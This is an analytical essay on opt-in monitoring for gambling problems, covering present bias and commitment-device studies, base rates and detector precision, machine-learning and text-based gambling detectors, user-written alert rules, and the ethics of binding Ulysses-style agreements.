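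## When choosing a commitment says little about self-control

People have to seek out a self-exclusion register such as Gamstop, whereas economists who study commitment devices usually offer one to every participant in an experiment and record who accepts. An app that asked all its users whether they wanted spending alerts would be similar. In these experiments, accepting is a far weaker sign of a self-control problem than joining a self-exclusion register is of a gambling problem. But the experiments deal with exercise, work, savings and phone use, where the problems are mostly milder than a compulsion, so they are better evidence of how people respond to offers than of how compulsive gamblers would.

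### Present bias, and knowing about it

Economists usually explain the demand for commitment by present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate rewards, so that later choices depart from earlier plans. Most of this work uses the quasi-hyperbolic model of David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. Leaving out ordinary discounting, which matters little over a few weeks, a person deciding at time $t$ tries to maximise

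$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

Here $u_t$ is what the person enjoys or suffers now, and everything later counts for only a fraction $\beta$ of its full value. Someone with a $\beta$ of 1 has no present bias. The parameter $\tilde\beta$ is what the person believes their $\beta$ will be in future decisions. Sophisticated people predict it correctly ($\tilde\beta=\beta$), and naive people expect to have no bias ($\tilde\beta=1$). Many people are somewhere in between.

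Suppose a gym visit gives a man $10 worth of better health later. His $\beta$ is 0.55 and his $\tilde\beta$ is 0.84, the averages that *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) estimated for the members of one gym. A week ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so he wants to go whenever the effort will cost him less than $10. On the day, the benefit feels like only $5.50, so he goes only if the effort costs less than that. Beforehand, though, he expects to go whenever it costs less than $8.40.

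If the effort costs $7, he plans and expects to go, but doesn't. He sees no need for a commitment device, although one could help him. If it costs $9, he correctly predicts that he will stay at home, and a penalty for skipping begins to appeal to him. Betting works the same way, except that the pleasure comes first and the cost later.

He would probably choose too small a penalty, though. If he pays it later, he discounts it just as he does the health benefit, so a penalty of $D$ gets him to the gym only if $\beta(10+D)$ is at least 9. Using his mistaken $\tilde\beta$, he thinks 72 cents would be enough, but he needs about $6.40. If he settles on $2, he skips the gym and loses the $2 as well.

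In theory, a fully naive person never wants commitment. A fully sophisticated person may want it but has a good reason to hesitate, because he will have to pay the penalty even on days when he is ill or the effort really isn't worth it. The more biased he knows he is, the larger the penalty he needs and the more those days cost him.

Carrera and colleagues show that even moderate uncertainty should eliminate most demand for commitment contracts. In one of their examples, nobody with a $\tilde\beta$ of 0.8 or more wants any contract once there is a 20% chance that the effort will outweigh the benefit. Yet in the earlier studies they list, an average of 37% of people accepted contracts with penalties, and 45% accepted contracts that removed options.

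### Committing to more gym visits, and to fewer

To find out who was accepting commitments, Carrera and colleagues recruited 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city. They offered each member either a guaranteed $80 or $80 only if the member went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only sensible reason to prefer it is to put pressure on yourself. Even so, 49% chose it. The share was 64% when the threshold was 8 days and 32% when it was 16.

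The contract also increased visits. The researchers gave the 12-day version to some members at random, and it added about 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and 4 for those who hadn't. Many economists would take such results as proof that about half the members knew they had a self-control problem.

But the researchers also offered members the reverse choice, between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came on *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 days. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment. A few people may want help staying away from the gym, but 43% of those who took the contract for 12 or more days also took the one for fewer than 12, and no self-control problem explains wanting both.

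Inattention doesn't explain it either. Only 3.5% of members failed an attention check, and leaving out everyone who seemed inattentive or confused lowered demand for the 11-day contract from 31% to 30%. Members could also tell the two contracts apart. Those who expected to make more visits thought they were more likely to meet the "more visits" target and less likely to meet the "fewer visits" target.

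The researchers separately measured whether members knew about their own bias. If a member expects to make about eight visits, raising her reward by $1 a visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay $10 for it, the extra $2 is presumably a premium she would pay to change her own behaviour. Members with a higher premium were only slightly more likely to choose a "more visits" contract, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation.

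That means a member one standard deviation above average would accept about 52% of the time, and a member one standard deviation below average about 46%. The first rate is 1.1 times the second, whereas Swedish problem gamblers were 6 to 8 times as likely as other people to have self-excluded. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that measurement error could hide part of the link. It probably doesn't hide most of it, because the same premium was clearly higher among members who aimed to attend much more often than they expected to.

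Before asking about contracts, the researchers showed about half the members a graph of their past visits. In the later rounds, they also told these members that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. The fuller version made members more realistic, lowering their average $\tilde\beta$ from 0.86 to 0.78. It also cut demand for the "more visits" contracts by about 8 percentage points, from 52%, so learning about a self-control problem made people in this experiment less likely to sign up for help with it. Someone who has just seen how rarely she goes is less confident of reaching 12 visits and more worried about losing the $80.

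### How mistakes look like demand

Carrera and colleagues think many members misjudged what an unfamiliar contract was worth to them. Others may have accepted because they like saying yes, or because they assumed researchers wouldn't offer something useless.

Mistakes in both directions don't cancel out when few people want what is offered, because many more people can take it by mistake than refuse it by mistake. In the paper's example, 5% of people want a contract and 10% of all people choose wrongly. The contract then attracts 4.5% of people who want it and 9.5% who don't. Take-up is 14%, nearly three times the real demand, and about two-thirds of it is error. A detector that monitors everyone produces many false flags for the same reason.

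Mistakes also explain why the same people chose opposite contracts. If neither contract appeals to most members, the people who accept one are mostly those who make the most mistakes, and they will often accept the other too.

The same error rate would cut the likelihood ratio from the pooled self-exclusion surveys from 29 to about 2. If 10% of problem gamblers and 10% of low-risk gamblers chose wrongly, their opt-in rates would rise from 15.2% and 0.53% to about 22% and 10%. Few people would join Gamstop that carelessly, but people might well accept a free feature that way if it popped up while they were setting up an app.

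### Studies that do find a link

Other experiments have found that people with more present bias are more likely to want commitment. In *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015), participants divided tedious work between dates, and those who put off more of it as the work got closer were more likely to want a binding commitment. But Carrera and colleagues point out that only 33% of these participants showed present bias, while 59% accepted a commitment. Even if every present-biased participant accepted, at least 26 of every 59 people who accepted showed no present bias. The likelihood ratio was therefore at most about 2.6.

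*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month study of data-entry workers in India who earned a fixed rate for each accurate entry. On some days, workers could set a target and receive only half the usual rate if they missed it. A target could only reduce their pay, but they set one 36% of the time.

The researchers also varied which day of the week each worker was paid. Output was 8% higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week, as you would expect if people work harder when the reward is close. Workers whose output rose more than average towards payday were 49% more likely than other workers to set a target. *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL, reports a gap of 13.8 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 42% and 28%. After two months' experience,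 the gap had grown to 20.6 points, making these workers 73% more likely to set one.

This growth is consistent with mistakes causing much of the early demand. Many workers tried targets when they first could, and their choices matched their behaviour better once they knew what a target did for them. So a person's tenth request for monitoring may be better evidence of a self-control problem than their first. Even in the later figures, the ratio is only about 1.7, although dividing workers at the average identifies those with serious problems only crudely.

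### Committing too weakly

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) tested a savings account in the Philippines with regular instalments and a penalty for falling three behind. Customers chose their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Of the 423 people offered the account, 114 (27%) opened one, and 55% of those defaulted and lost their penalty.

Bad luck could explain some of the defaults, but probably not most of them. Most customers either stopped paying straight after the opening deposit or completed their whole plan. If illness or lost work had caused the defaults, more customers would have failed partway through. About 80% had chosen the minimum penalty, and John thinks many customers chose penalties too small to make them save, the same mistake the man made with his $2 gym penalty.

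Present bias on its own predicted who defaulted, but not who opened an account. Among people with present bias, those who seemed more aware of it were less likely to open an account, but when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Their lower take-up agrees with the fall in demand at the gym after members learned about their own habits. However, John's measure of awareness is rather indirect. It combines answers about hypothetical or real cash payments with a question about how quickly people would be tempted to use up ten restaurant vouchers.

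Offering the account still raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, or about three days' wages. But the account suited only some of the people who opened one. Others had misjudged themselves, and a bank that knew only who had signed up couldn't have told the two groups apart.

### When nearly everyone signs up

Take-up was much higher in an experiment with phone limits. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and gave a random 60% of them a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. New limits took effect the next day. Most people could extend a limit when it ran out, usually after a wait of up to 20 minutes, but some couldn't extend it at all.

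Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of people with the tool set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 minutes a day less on social media, web browsers and YouTube than people without it, a 16% reduction. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

The surveys had asked people how much they would ideally use each app and encouraged them to set limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had less effect without this help. At the start, only 23% of participants were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps, and 34% were not interested at all. Since only 11% never set a real limit, at least two-thirds of the uninterested people must have set one. Only 5% of the people who completed the first survey were already using an app to limit their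 phone use.

If 89% of people sign up, knowing that someone has signed up tells you almost nothing about them. Let $p$ be the base rate, $u_1$ the opt-in rate among people with the condition, and $u$ the uptake among everyone. People with the condition who opt in make up a share $p\,u_1$ of the whole group, so

$$\text{prevalence among those who opt in} = \frac{p\,u_1}{u} \le \frac{p}{u}$$

The inequality holds because $u_1$ can't exceed 100%. If 1% of people have a compulsion and 89% of everyone opts in, then at most 1.12% of those who opt in have a compulsion, even if everyone with a compulsion opts in.

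This limit on the likelihood ratio needs only the total uptake, which anyone running a scheme can count, and an estimate of the base rate. The earlier limit used the opt-in rate among people without the condition, which is hard to find out. The table applies the new limit to the detector from the earlier examples.

| Uptake | Highest possible prevalence among those who opt in | Highest possible precision |
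|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 14% |
| 89% | 1.12% | 15% |
| 50% | 2% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 2% | 50% | 94% |

Real schemes will do worse than this, because many people with a compulsion never sign up. If 38% of people with a compulsion signed up, which matches the highest rate in the Swedish surveys, and overall uptake was 5%, then 7.6% of those who opted in would have a compulsion, instead of 20%.

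Setting a limit was also weak evidence of a self-control problem in the phone study. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, estimate that self-control problems account for more than 100 minutes of daily use for 13% of participants, and less than 10 minutes for 22%. Since 89% of participants set limits, the heavily affected group could be at most about 15% of those who did, and at least half of the barely affected group must have set one too.

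The tool in the phone study was meant to help people and it did, so high uptake wasn't a flaw. Participants kept their limits for weeks, and those who scored higher on a survey of phone addiction tended to set tighter ones, so the limits weren't just the result of people accepting an offer. The way people used the tool was therefore informative, even though their decision to use it was not. For a service with an easy switch, how strict a user's settings are and whether the user keeps them could be more informative than whether the user turned the switch on.

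### What friction filters out

Making sign-up harder lowers uptake, which raises the limit on prevalence. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues list, take-up of penalty contracts averaged 47% when people risked money the researchers had given them and 22% when they risked their own. These were different studies of different people, so the contrast is only suggestive. But within a single experiment in India by Frank Schilbach, which John reviews, 49% of participants chose payments that depended on staying sober when the choice was free, and 32% when it cost them money.

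When friction lowers uptake, the prevalence of compulsive behaviour among those who still opt in rises only if the friction deters a larger share of people without a problem than of people with one.

Charging for a phone-limit tool seems to help somewhat in identifying compulsive users. When Allcott and colleagues asked people to choose between keeping the tool for three more weeks and taking cash, 58% would give up at least some money for it, and 20% would give up more than $10. People who valued it more also tended to score higher on the addiction survey. If the tool had cost $10, about 20% would have taken it, so compulsive use could have been at most five times as common among them as in the whole sample, though the real increase would surely have been smaller.

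Penalties for failure can deter the people most likely to fail. Suppose a scheme takes $100 from anyone who breaks a promise not to bet for a month. A man who is 90% sure he'll keep the promise expects to lose $10, while a man who knows he has only a 30% chance expects to lose $70. Unless the second man thinks the penalty will change his behaviour a great deal, he will stay away, and the scheme will mostly attract people who hardly need it.

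Requiring effort at the start is usually a better filter, because the effort is about the same for everyone and people with more to gain are more willing to make it. That may be why so many people in British Columbia's casino scheme were problem gamblers. But present bias also affects whether people do the paperwork. If monitoring would be worth $10 to the man from the gym example, it feels worth only $5.50 when he has the form in front of him, so he won't fill it in if avoiding the bother is worth $6 to him. A cautious man with no present bias and the same $10 to gain would fill it in. Requiring effort therefore selects for people with a compulsion only if they have enough extra to gain to outweigh their present bias, and know that they do.

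The savings account in John's study had both kinds of friction. Customers had to complete a good deal of paperwork, agree to a penalty and then wait a week before paying their opening deposit. Of the 159 people who signed, 45 never paid it. Even after these people dropped out, present bias didn't predict who remained.

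## What detection adds once someone has opted in

In the Swedish survey by Håkansson and Komzia, 56% of people who had used Spelpaus were problem gamblers. If 1,000 people like them asked for monitoring, a system that treated them all as problem gamblers, without any detection, would be right 56% of the time. The detector from the earlier examples, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would flag 448 of the 560 problem gamblers and 22 of the other 440 people, so about 95% of its flags would be right.

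However, 112 of the 530 people the detector would leave unflagged (21%) would have the problem. When the same detector screens gamblers of whom 1% have the problem, only about 0.2% of the people it leaves unflagged have it. An assistant that told unflagged users they showed no sign of a problem would almost always be right in the general population, but would be wrong for about one in five of these volunteers.

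Even so, the detector is much more useful among the volunteers, because without it you would be much less sure who has a compulsion. At a base rate of 1%, you would be wrong about 1% of people if you assumed that nobody had a compulsion, and about 5% if you relied on the detector. At a base rate of 56%, you would be wrong about 44% of people if you assumed that everyone had one, and the detector cuts that to 13%.

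Problem gamblers would probably make up a smaller share of people who ask only for monitoring. The Swedish likelihood ratios and a 4% base rate imply a share of 20% to 25%. At 25%, only 7% of the people the detector didn't flag would be problem gamblers.

### From people to sessions

A man who asks for monitoring because he can't control his betting learns little from a message that he may have a gambling problem. He wants to know whether tonight is one of the bad nights. The system therefore has to flag sessions rather than people, and bad sessions may be rare even among people with a compulsion.

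Suppose 60% of an opted-in group have a compulsion, 5% of those people's sessions are compulsive, and everyone gambles equally often. Then 3% of the group's sessions are compulsive. Out of 10,000 sessions, the detector flags 240 of the 300 compulsive ones and 485 of the other 9,700. Its precision is 33%, so about two in three alerts are wrong.

A more selective sign-up process can't raise precision much. If everyone in the group had a compulsion, 5% of sessions would be compulsive and precision would be only 46%. To reach 80% precision in the original group, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.4%.

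The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If half of the affected people's sessions were compulsive, 30% of all sessions would be compulsive and precision would be 87%. Lapses are therefore hardest to flag accurately when they are rare, although a person who has mostly recovered may care about those most.

Low precision may also be tolerable if alerts are infrequent. If a man with a compulsion gambles 100 times a year and five of those sessions are bad, he would get about four correct alerts and five false ones. He might accept nine alerts a year, but his sister might not if they all went to her.

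Researchers have started to study individual gambling episodes as well as the people who gamble. The study protocol *Identifying Predictors of Gambling Episodes and Craving Using Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes a project that aims to predict when people gamble and when they crave gambling. For 28 days, 109 at-risk gamblers in Switzerland and Korea answered three short surveys a day about their gambling, craving, sleep and mood while an Apple Watch recorded their heart rate and activity. Craving is closer to a compulsive session than anything in a bank statement, though neither gambling nor craving is the same as one. The method also depends on volunteers, because few other people would answer that many surveys.

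### How gambling detectors work

Most gambling detectors start with an operator's records of bets, deposits and withdrawals. Software turns these into a set of numbers summarising each player's recent behaviour, often over 30 days. Auer and Griffiths, in their 2022 study of casino players, treated bets less than 15 minutes apart as part of the same session. They counted deposits per session and measured how often a player finished with less than €5 in the account. Problem gamblers averaged 1.41 deposits per session, compared with 1.04 for other players.

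Some detectors add up warning signs. Auer and Griffiths describe one from the Senet Group, an organisation founded by British bookmakers, which scores nine markers of harm from 0 to 3. The markers include late-night gambling, failed deposits and more frequent deposits. A total of 8 or more out of 27 leads to an intervention. The PGSI has the same range and cut-off but measures something different. On an average day, fewer than 1% of customers of the betting company bwin scored high enough for an intervention.

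Other detectors use machine learning, which needs data on past players, each labelled by whether they had the outcome the detector is meant to find, such as a PGSI score of 8 or more or a later self-exclusion. The software finds patterns that separate players who had the outcome from those who didn't, and uses them to give each new player a score. The operator chooses a threshold score for flagging players. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false flags.

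Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen player with the label a higher score than a randomly chosen player without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect.

Hopfgartner and colleagues used gambling records from November and December 2020 to predict who would self-exclude the following January. Of the 25,720 players, 1.61% did. The researchers trained five types of model on data from five countries and tested them on a sixth, repeating this for each country. The best AUC in each country ranged from 0.67 in Spain to 0.79 in Austria. In five of the six countries, the amounts players deposited, bet or lost added nothing to the predictions once the researchers had accounted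 for patterns such as how often players deposited.

A simple baseline for these models flagged anyone who had self-excluded in the previous 30 days, which was possible because an exclusion could last as little as 24 hours. Of the 204 players with a recent self-exclusion, 12.75% excluded themselves again in January, compared with 1.52% of the others. Yet the rule's AUC was only 0.51 to 0.55, depending on the country, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

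The rule scored badly because it caught only 26 of the 414 future self-excluders, even though the people it flagged were about eight times as likely to self-exclude. Opting in scores badly for the same reason. The AUC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the pooled self-exclusion rates of 15.2% and 0.53% give an AUC of about 0.57, despite a likelihood ratio of 29. Anyone comparing signals by AUC alone would therefore reject opting in, even though it is very informative.

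### Detectors trained on questionnaires

A label based on the PGSI is closer to what a compulsion flag is supposed to mean. Auer and Griffiths's 2022 detector used one and reached an AUC of 0.73. *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) tested five types of model on customers of a North American gambling site. The model with the highest AUC reached 0.79, but only 23% of the people it flagged were problem gamblers. Flagging everyone would have been correct about 17% of the time.

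That precision is surprisingly low. If scores in both groups followed bell curves, and a detector with that AUC caught half the problem gamblers, about 44% of the people it flagged would be problem gamblers. The test group had only about 190 people, so chance may explain some of the difference. Either way, a detector with an AUC near 0.8 can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

The University of Sydney's *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* summarises a study of 1,470 Australian customers. The study's models had a sensitivity of 65% to 76%, a specificity of 71% to 84% and a precision of 33% to 50%. The table compares the detector from the earlier examples with one whose sensitivity and specificity are near the middle of these ranges.

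| Share of the group with the problem | Precision at 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Unflagged people with the problem | Precision at 70% sensitivity, 78% specificity | Unflagged people with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the worked example) | 14% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 25% (a plausible monitored group) | 84% | 7% | 51% | 11% |
| 56% (Swedish self-excluders) | 95% | 21% | 80% | 33% |
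| 74% (British Columbia enrollees) | 98% | 37% | 90% | 52% |

Opting in is stronger evidence of a problem than a flag from the weaker detector. Opting in multiplied the odds of a problem by 6 to 8 in the Swedish surveys, whereas a flag from this detector multiplies them by only about 3. In a group like the British Columbia enrollees, more than half of the people the detector left unflagged would have a problem.

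Opting in may also let the system ask questions. When the Sydney researchers added customers' answers about how satisfied they were with their gambling and how many betting accounts they had, the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.85. Nearly all the improvement came from the satisfaction question. Some of that improvement may reflect willingness to admit to a problem, since someone who hides one when answering the PGSI may also claim to be satisfied.

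If people are willing to answer questions, they could fill in the PGSI when they sign up, which takes a minute or two. Their answers would describe their gambling more directly than scores predicted from their deposits. Detection software would then be most useful for detecting changes between questionnaires.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Studies tend to report the highest accuracy when the groups they compare are easy to tell apart. Auer and Griffiths's 2026 paper discusses a detector for a gambling site in Quebec that reached an AUC of 0.84. The sample included anyone who had placed at least one bet in the previous year. Auer and Griffiths suspect that many low scorers had barely gambled recently, so the detector could do well partly by distinguishing active gamblers from inactive ones. Few people who ask for monitoring would be inactive.

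In their own study, Auer and Griffiths left out 648 people who played only the lottery, of whom 6.3% were problem gamblers. Excluding them made the task harder but the result more useful because, they argued, any model would otherwise mainly have learned that lottery-only players were less likely to have a problem.

Moderate-risk gamblers are especially hard to classify. Auer and Griffiths summarise a French study by Perrot and colleagues of people who bet on poker, horses or sport. Its model correctly classified 85% of problem gamblers and 84% of non-problem gamblers, but only 12% of moderate-risk gamblers, who scored 5 to 7. In Håkansson and Komzia's survey, more than half of the self-excluders who weren't problem gamblers were at moderate risk. So the people who opt in without a compulsion may be the ones who are hard for a detector to classify.

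Detectors that read text have the same difficulty. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2022* (2025) describes a competition to find 81 people with signs of a gambling problem among about 2,000 other social media users. *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models* (Smith, Reiter and Peters, 2023) reports that the eRisk competitions drew many of these other users from forums unrelated to gambling. A system could therefore do well by recognising posts about gambling. Smith and colleagues cite F1 scores between 0.27 and 0.87, where F1 combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1.

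The 2025 MentalRiskES competition used Spanish-language posts from people who all gambled. Thompson and Errecalde (2025), in *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder*, report that their two best systems took first and second place with accuracies of only 57% and 58%. Labelling everyone high-risk would have been 52% accurate, since 83 of the 160 people in the test were at high risk.

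Thompson and Errecalde also found that 82% of high-risk users and 78% of low-risk users posted mostly between six in the evening and six in the morning. The small difference between the groups weakens the case for a detector that treats midnight deposits as a strong warning sign.

These results probably understate what current AI could do. The posts averaged fewer than ten words, and the systems were much smaller than today's language models. An assistant with two years of messages would have far more text to work from. But the organisers had also labelled people by reading their posts, so a better system might only match their judgement more often.

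Smith and colleagues tried an easier task, identifying posts about problem gambling on a German forum. One version of their model had a precision of 95% and found 59% of the relevant posts. Another found 91%, but its precision was only 61%. Many of its false alarms were posts that used words such as "money", "problem" and "help" to complain about casinos that hadn't paid out.

The researchers labelled a post as problem gambling even if the gambler was the writer's friend or relative. That makes sense for a forum moderator looking for relevant posts, but an assistant that copied the approach might flag a woman for writing about her brother's gambling.

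### Learning who asks for help

Many gambling detectors use self-exclusion as their training label, as in Hopfgartner and colleagues' work. They therefore learn to recognise people who ask to be blocked, whether or not those people have a compulsion.

A model that perfectly predicted who would ever self-exclude would flag everyone in a group of self-excluders, so it couldn't identify which of them have a compulsion. In the Swedish group, its precision for compulsion would be 56%, the same as flagging everyone without a detector.

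Real models would do somewhat better, because some predictors of self-exclusion, such as frequent deposits within a session, are also signs of a gambling problem. But in Hopfgartner and colleagues' study, players who had previously self-excluded or often changed their limits were also more likely to self-exclude. Those two predictors would be less informative in a group where everyone had already asked for help.

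Catania and Griffiths advise operators not to assume that customers who exclude themselves within days of registering are problem gamblers, and to concentrate on heavier gamblers who have been active for at least a month. That would remove some misleading labels, but also people who relapse on a new site and quickly block themselves.

*Unmasking Risky Habits* (Sándor and Bakó, 2024) avoids these labels by having software sort players into groups without being told who has a problem. This fixes the fault in the labels, but the software can find a group of unusual gamblers without any evidence that they want to stop or are unable to.

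PGSI labels don't guarantee that a detector will work in a new group either. In Auer and Griffiths's 2022 study, 46% of problem gamblers had taken a break from play in the previous 30 days, against 12% of the others. The problem gamblers also deposited less, €432 against €631, probably because the breaks left them with fewer days to gamble. A model trained on these players could treat low monthly deposits as a warning sign. That would be a mistake among people who asked for monitoring without a block, because their problem gambling could show up as higher deposits.

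A detector that works well among volunteers may do badly if an operator later runs it on all its customers. Many of them would gamble in ways that volunteers rarely do, and the detector's thresholds would suit a group in which problems are common.

Researchers have rarely checked these detectors against people's own reports. Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023), in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, reviewed 56 articles and two reports and found relatively few that combined gambling records with self-reports.

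Ajhari, Aji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Online Gambling Detection Systems* that detectors can also become less accurate as gambling habits change. But *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* describes surveys of 9,145 users of the Quebec site in 2019 and 11,258 in 2022, and concludes that such systems can remain stable in practice. Stability over 30 months is good evidence against a rapid loss of accuracy on that site, though the researchers didn't test a group that had opted in.

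### Rules that the user writes

A user can avoid many of these problems by writing a rule, such as "tell me if I deposit twice in one night". The assistant then only has to count deposits, which requires no training labels, base rate or diagnosis. If the man with seven deposits had set this rule, he would have received a message after the second.

The rule also uses his memory of his bad nights, which operators don't have. Researchers have chosen similar signs. Auer and Griffiths's 2022 paper cites two studies that defined chasing losses as making three or more deposits within 12 hours, or depositing less than an hour after a bet.

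An alert for a user's second deposit in a session might perform badly as a compulsion flag. Suppose he deposits twice in 90% of his compulsive sessions and 10% of his other sessions. If 3% of his sessions were compulsive, only about 22% of the alerts would come during a compulsive one. But he asked to be told about second deposits, and every alert would correctly report one, leaving him to decide what it means.

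There is some evidence that this kind of message helps. Auer and Griffiths's 2026 paper cites earlier research in which players spent less when reminded that they had reached their personal limits. Auer works for neccton, a company that sells player-tracking software, so he has an interest in such tools succeeding. The reminders in that research came from gambling operators, and an assistant's message might be easier to ignore because it wouldn't appear in the game.

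A rule about second deposits misses a single deposit of $900. It also misses bets placed with cash or through an account the assistant can't see. The rule needs to define "one night" too, because an assistant that restarts its count at midnight would miss a second deposit at 12:10 a.m. if the first was at 11:50 p.m.

Because the user knows the rule, he can also get around it. He might deposit $300 at the start of the evening to avoid a message about a second $40 deposit, and lose more than he would have without the rule. A limit on total deposits would help, but he would have to think of adding one.

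People who underestimate their own problem may write rules that are too lenient, much as most of John's savings customers chose the smallest penalty. Someone who thinks his only weakness is betting on late-night tennis won't write a rule about prediction markets at lunchtime. A detector could pick up weeks of rising lunchtime deposits, and catching problems the user didn't foresee is the best reason to run one alongside the rules.

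The detector could show him, without any accusation, that he had started depositing at lunchtime, and offer him a rule about it. If the pattern was harmless, he could say no, and the false alarm would have meant answering only one question.

If a user sets a vague rule such as "tell me when I'm getting carried away", the assistant again has to judge their state of mind. It could ask the user to be more specific, or ask them the next morning which sessions felt out of control and use the answers as labels. But if they gamble 100 times a year and five of those sessions are bad, a year of answers would provide only five examples of a bad session, which is very little to learn from.

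## Whether an earlier request answers the charge of paternalism

A user who wrote a rule himself can hardly complain that someone else imposed it, but he may still come to object to it, most likely when it gets in his way. Philosophers use the term "Ulysses contract" for an agreement that others will hold a person to an earlier decision even if he later objects. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be let go. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

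Suppose that in January the man with the seven deposits asks his bank to refuse all payments to betting companies until the end of the year, and to ignore him if he changes his mind. In June he withdraws the request. The bank is being paternalistic if it keeps the block, but if it lifts the block as soon as he asks, the block protects him only until he wants to bet.

### Four things a person can agree to

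How serious the interference is depends on what he agreed to and what the bank does. The bank could monitor his transactions, message him about them, message someone else, or stop his payments. Each of these deprives him of something different, so agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to another.

He loses privacy when the bank monitors his betting. He may want a record of it only to show a counsellor. A midnight message telling him that he seems to be losing control would then be an intrusion, even if the bank worked it out from records he had agreed to share.

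A message to him at least leaves the decision to him and keeps his secret, but a message to his sister reveals it permanently. She may start checking up on him or tell their parents. If he tells the system at one in the morning not to contact her and it contacts her anyway, he can't undo that the next day by changing his settings.

Stopping a payment takes away a choice but needn't reveal anything to anyone, so it differs in kind from telling his sister. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) mentions implants that would send a signal if a person drank, and others that would immobilise him. A very private man might prefer to be immobilised. For the same reason, someone who accepts Gamstop's complete block on licensed online betting hasn't thereby agreed to let software analyse his messages or to have his family phoned.

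The January request also had two parts. He asked the bank to stop his payments, and to keep stopping them when he objected. Many people would want only the first part, a block they could cancel. The bank can claim in June to be following his wishes only because he gave the second instruction, and that claim covers just his payments.

If a bank blocked payments only when a detector flagged a session, a customer could escape the block by withdrawing his permission for the monitoring. To hold him to the block, the bank would also have to keep monitoring him against his will, so he needs to know when he first asks for the block that he is agreeing to both.

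### Why the latest answer usually counts

People usually go by someone's latest answer. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty imagines that Alfred has arranged for a friend to pierce his ear but loses his nerve on the morning of the piercing. It would be wrong for the friend to pierce the ear, even knowing that Alfred always loses his nerve and always regrets backing out.

Dougherty argues that respect for autonomy doesn't by itself explain why a present refusal overrides earlier consent, because Alfred made both decisions, and following his earlier one would also let him run his own life. By contrast, people can't take back promises whenever they like. Dougherty's explanation is that everyone does better under a rule that favours present refusals, because people learn over time and revise their values, usually for the better. It is also easier to ask someone what he wants now than to establish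 what he agreed to months ago, and a mistake about the earlier agreement could lead to a terrible violation, especially where sex is concerned.

The worry about memory hardly applies to the bank, which has the January request in writing. Dougherty accepts that an explicit contract can make consent irrevocable, particularly when the other party relies on it and the person has little to lose. A year without betting is a small loss for most people, but nobody relies on the man's abstinence as a tenant relies on a lease. The point about learning still applies, because he may have learned something relevant in the five months since his request.

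The bank can't get round this by saying that it made the customer a promise, because the person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Schelling saw this difficulty, and described how American law treated a similar situation. Someone who checked into a weight-loss camp couldn't legally bind the managers to keep him there once he asked to leave. He could agree to pay them only if they kept him there, but he couldn't sue them for letting him go. Gamstop goes further, since its users can't cancel a block during its term.

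The bank's block needs a justification, because the money is the man's own and the block covers every betting site at once. But the bank is only refusing a service, so its justification can be weaker than the one Alfred's friend would need to put a needle through his ear, or the one needed to keep someone in a locked ward.

Dougherty's rule protects only "well-formed" refusals, meaning refusals made in a suitable state of mind. If the Sirens' song drives Ulysses mad, his crew can ignore him. The philosopher Andy Egan devised a harder case, in which the song leaves Ulysses sane but changes his preferences, so that he calmly decides to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks the crew would then have to untie him. When he put the case to the audience at a philosophy conference, they voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up. The vote doesn't settle the question, but it shows that philosophers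 disagree about a case that is uncomfortably close to gambling.

The man's state of mind in June could vary just as much. Suppose he writes to the bank at ten to midnight on a Saturday, two minutes after it refused a $100 deposit. The day before, he had told his sister how glad he was of the block. Or suppose he writes at lunchtime on a Tuesday. He has finished a course of treatment, hasn't tried to bet since January, and has decided after several weeks' thought that he would like to put $10 on a horse race with his colleagues.

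The man who writes on Tuesday seems to have changed his mind for good reasons. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, treats the ability to do so as morally valuable, and argues that long commitments put people's old plans and values ahead of their new ones. If the bank holds him to the January request, it enforces a plan he made before the treatment.

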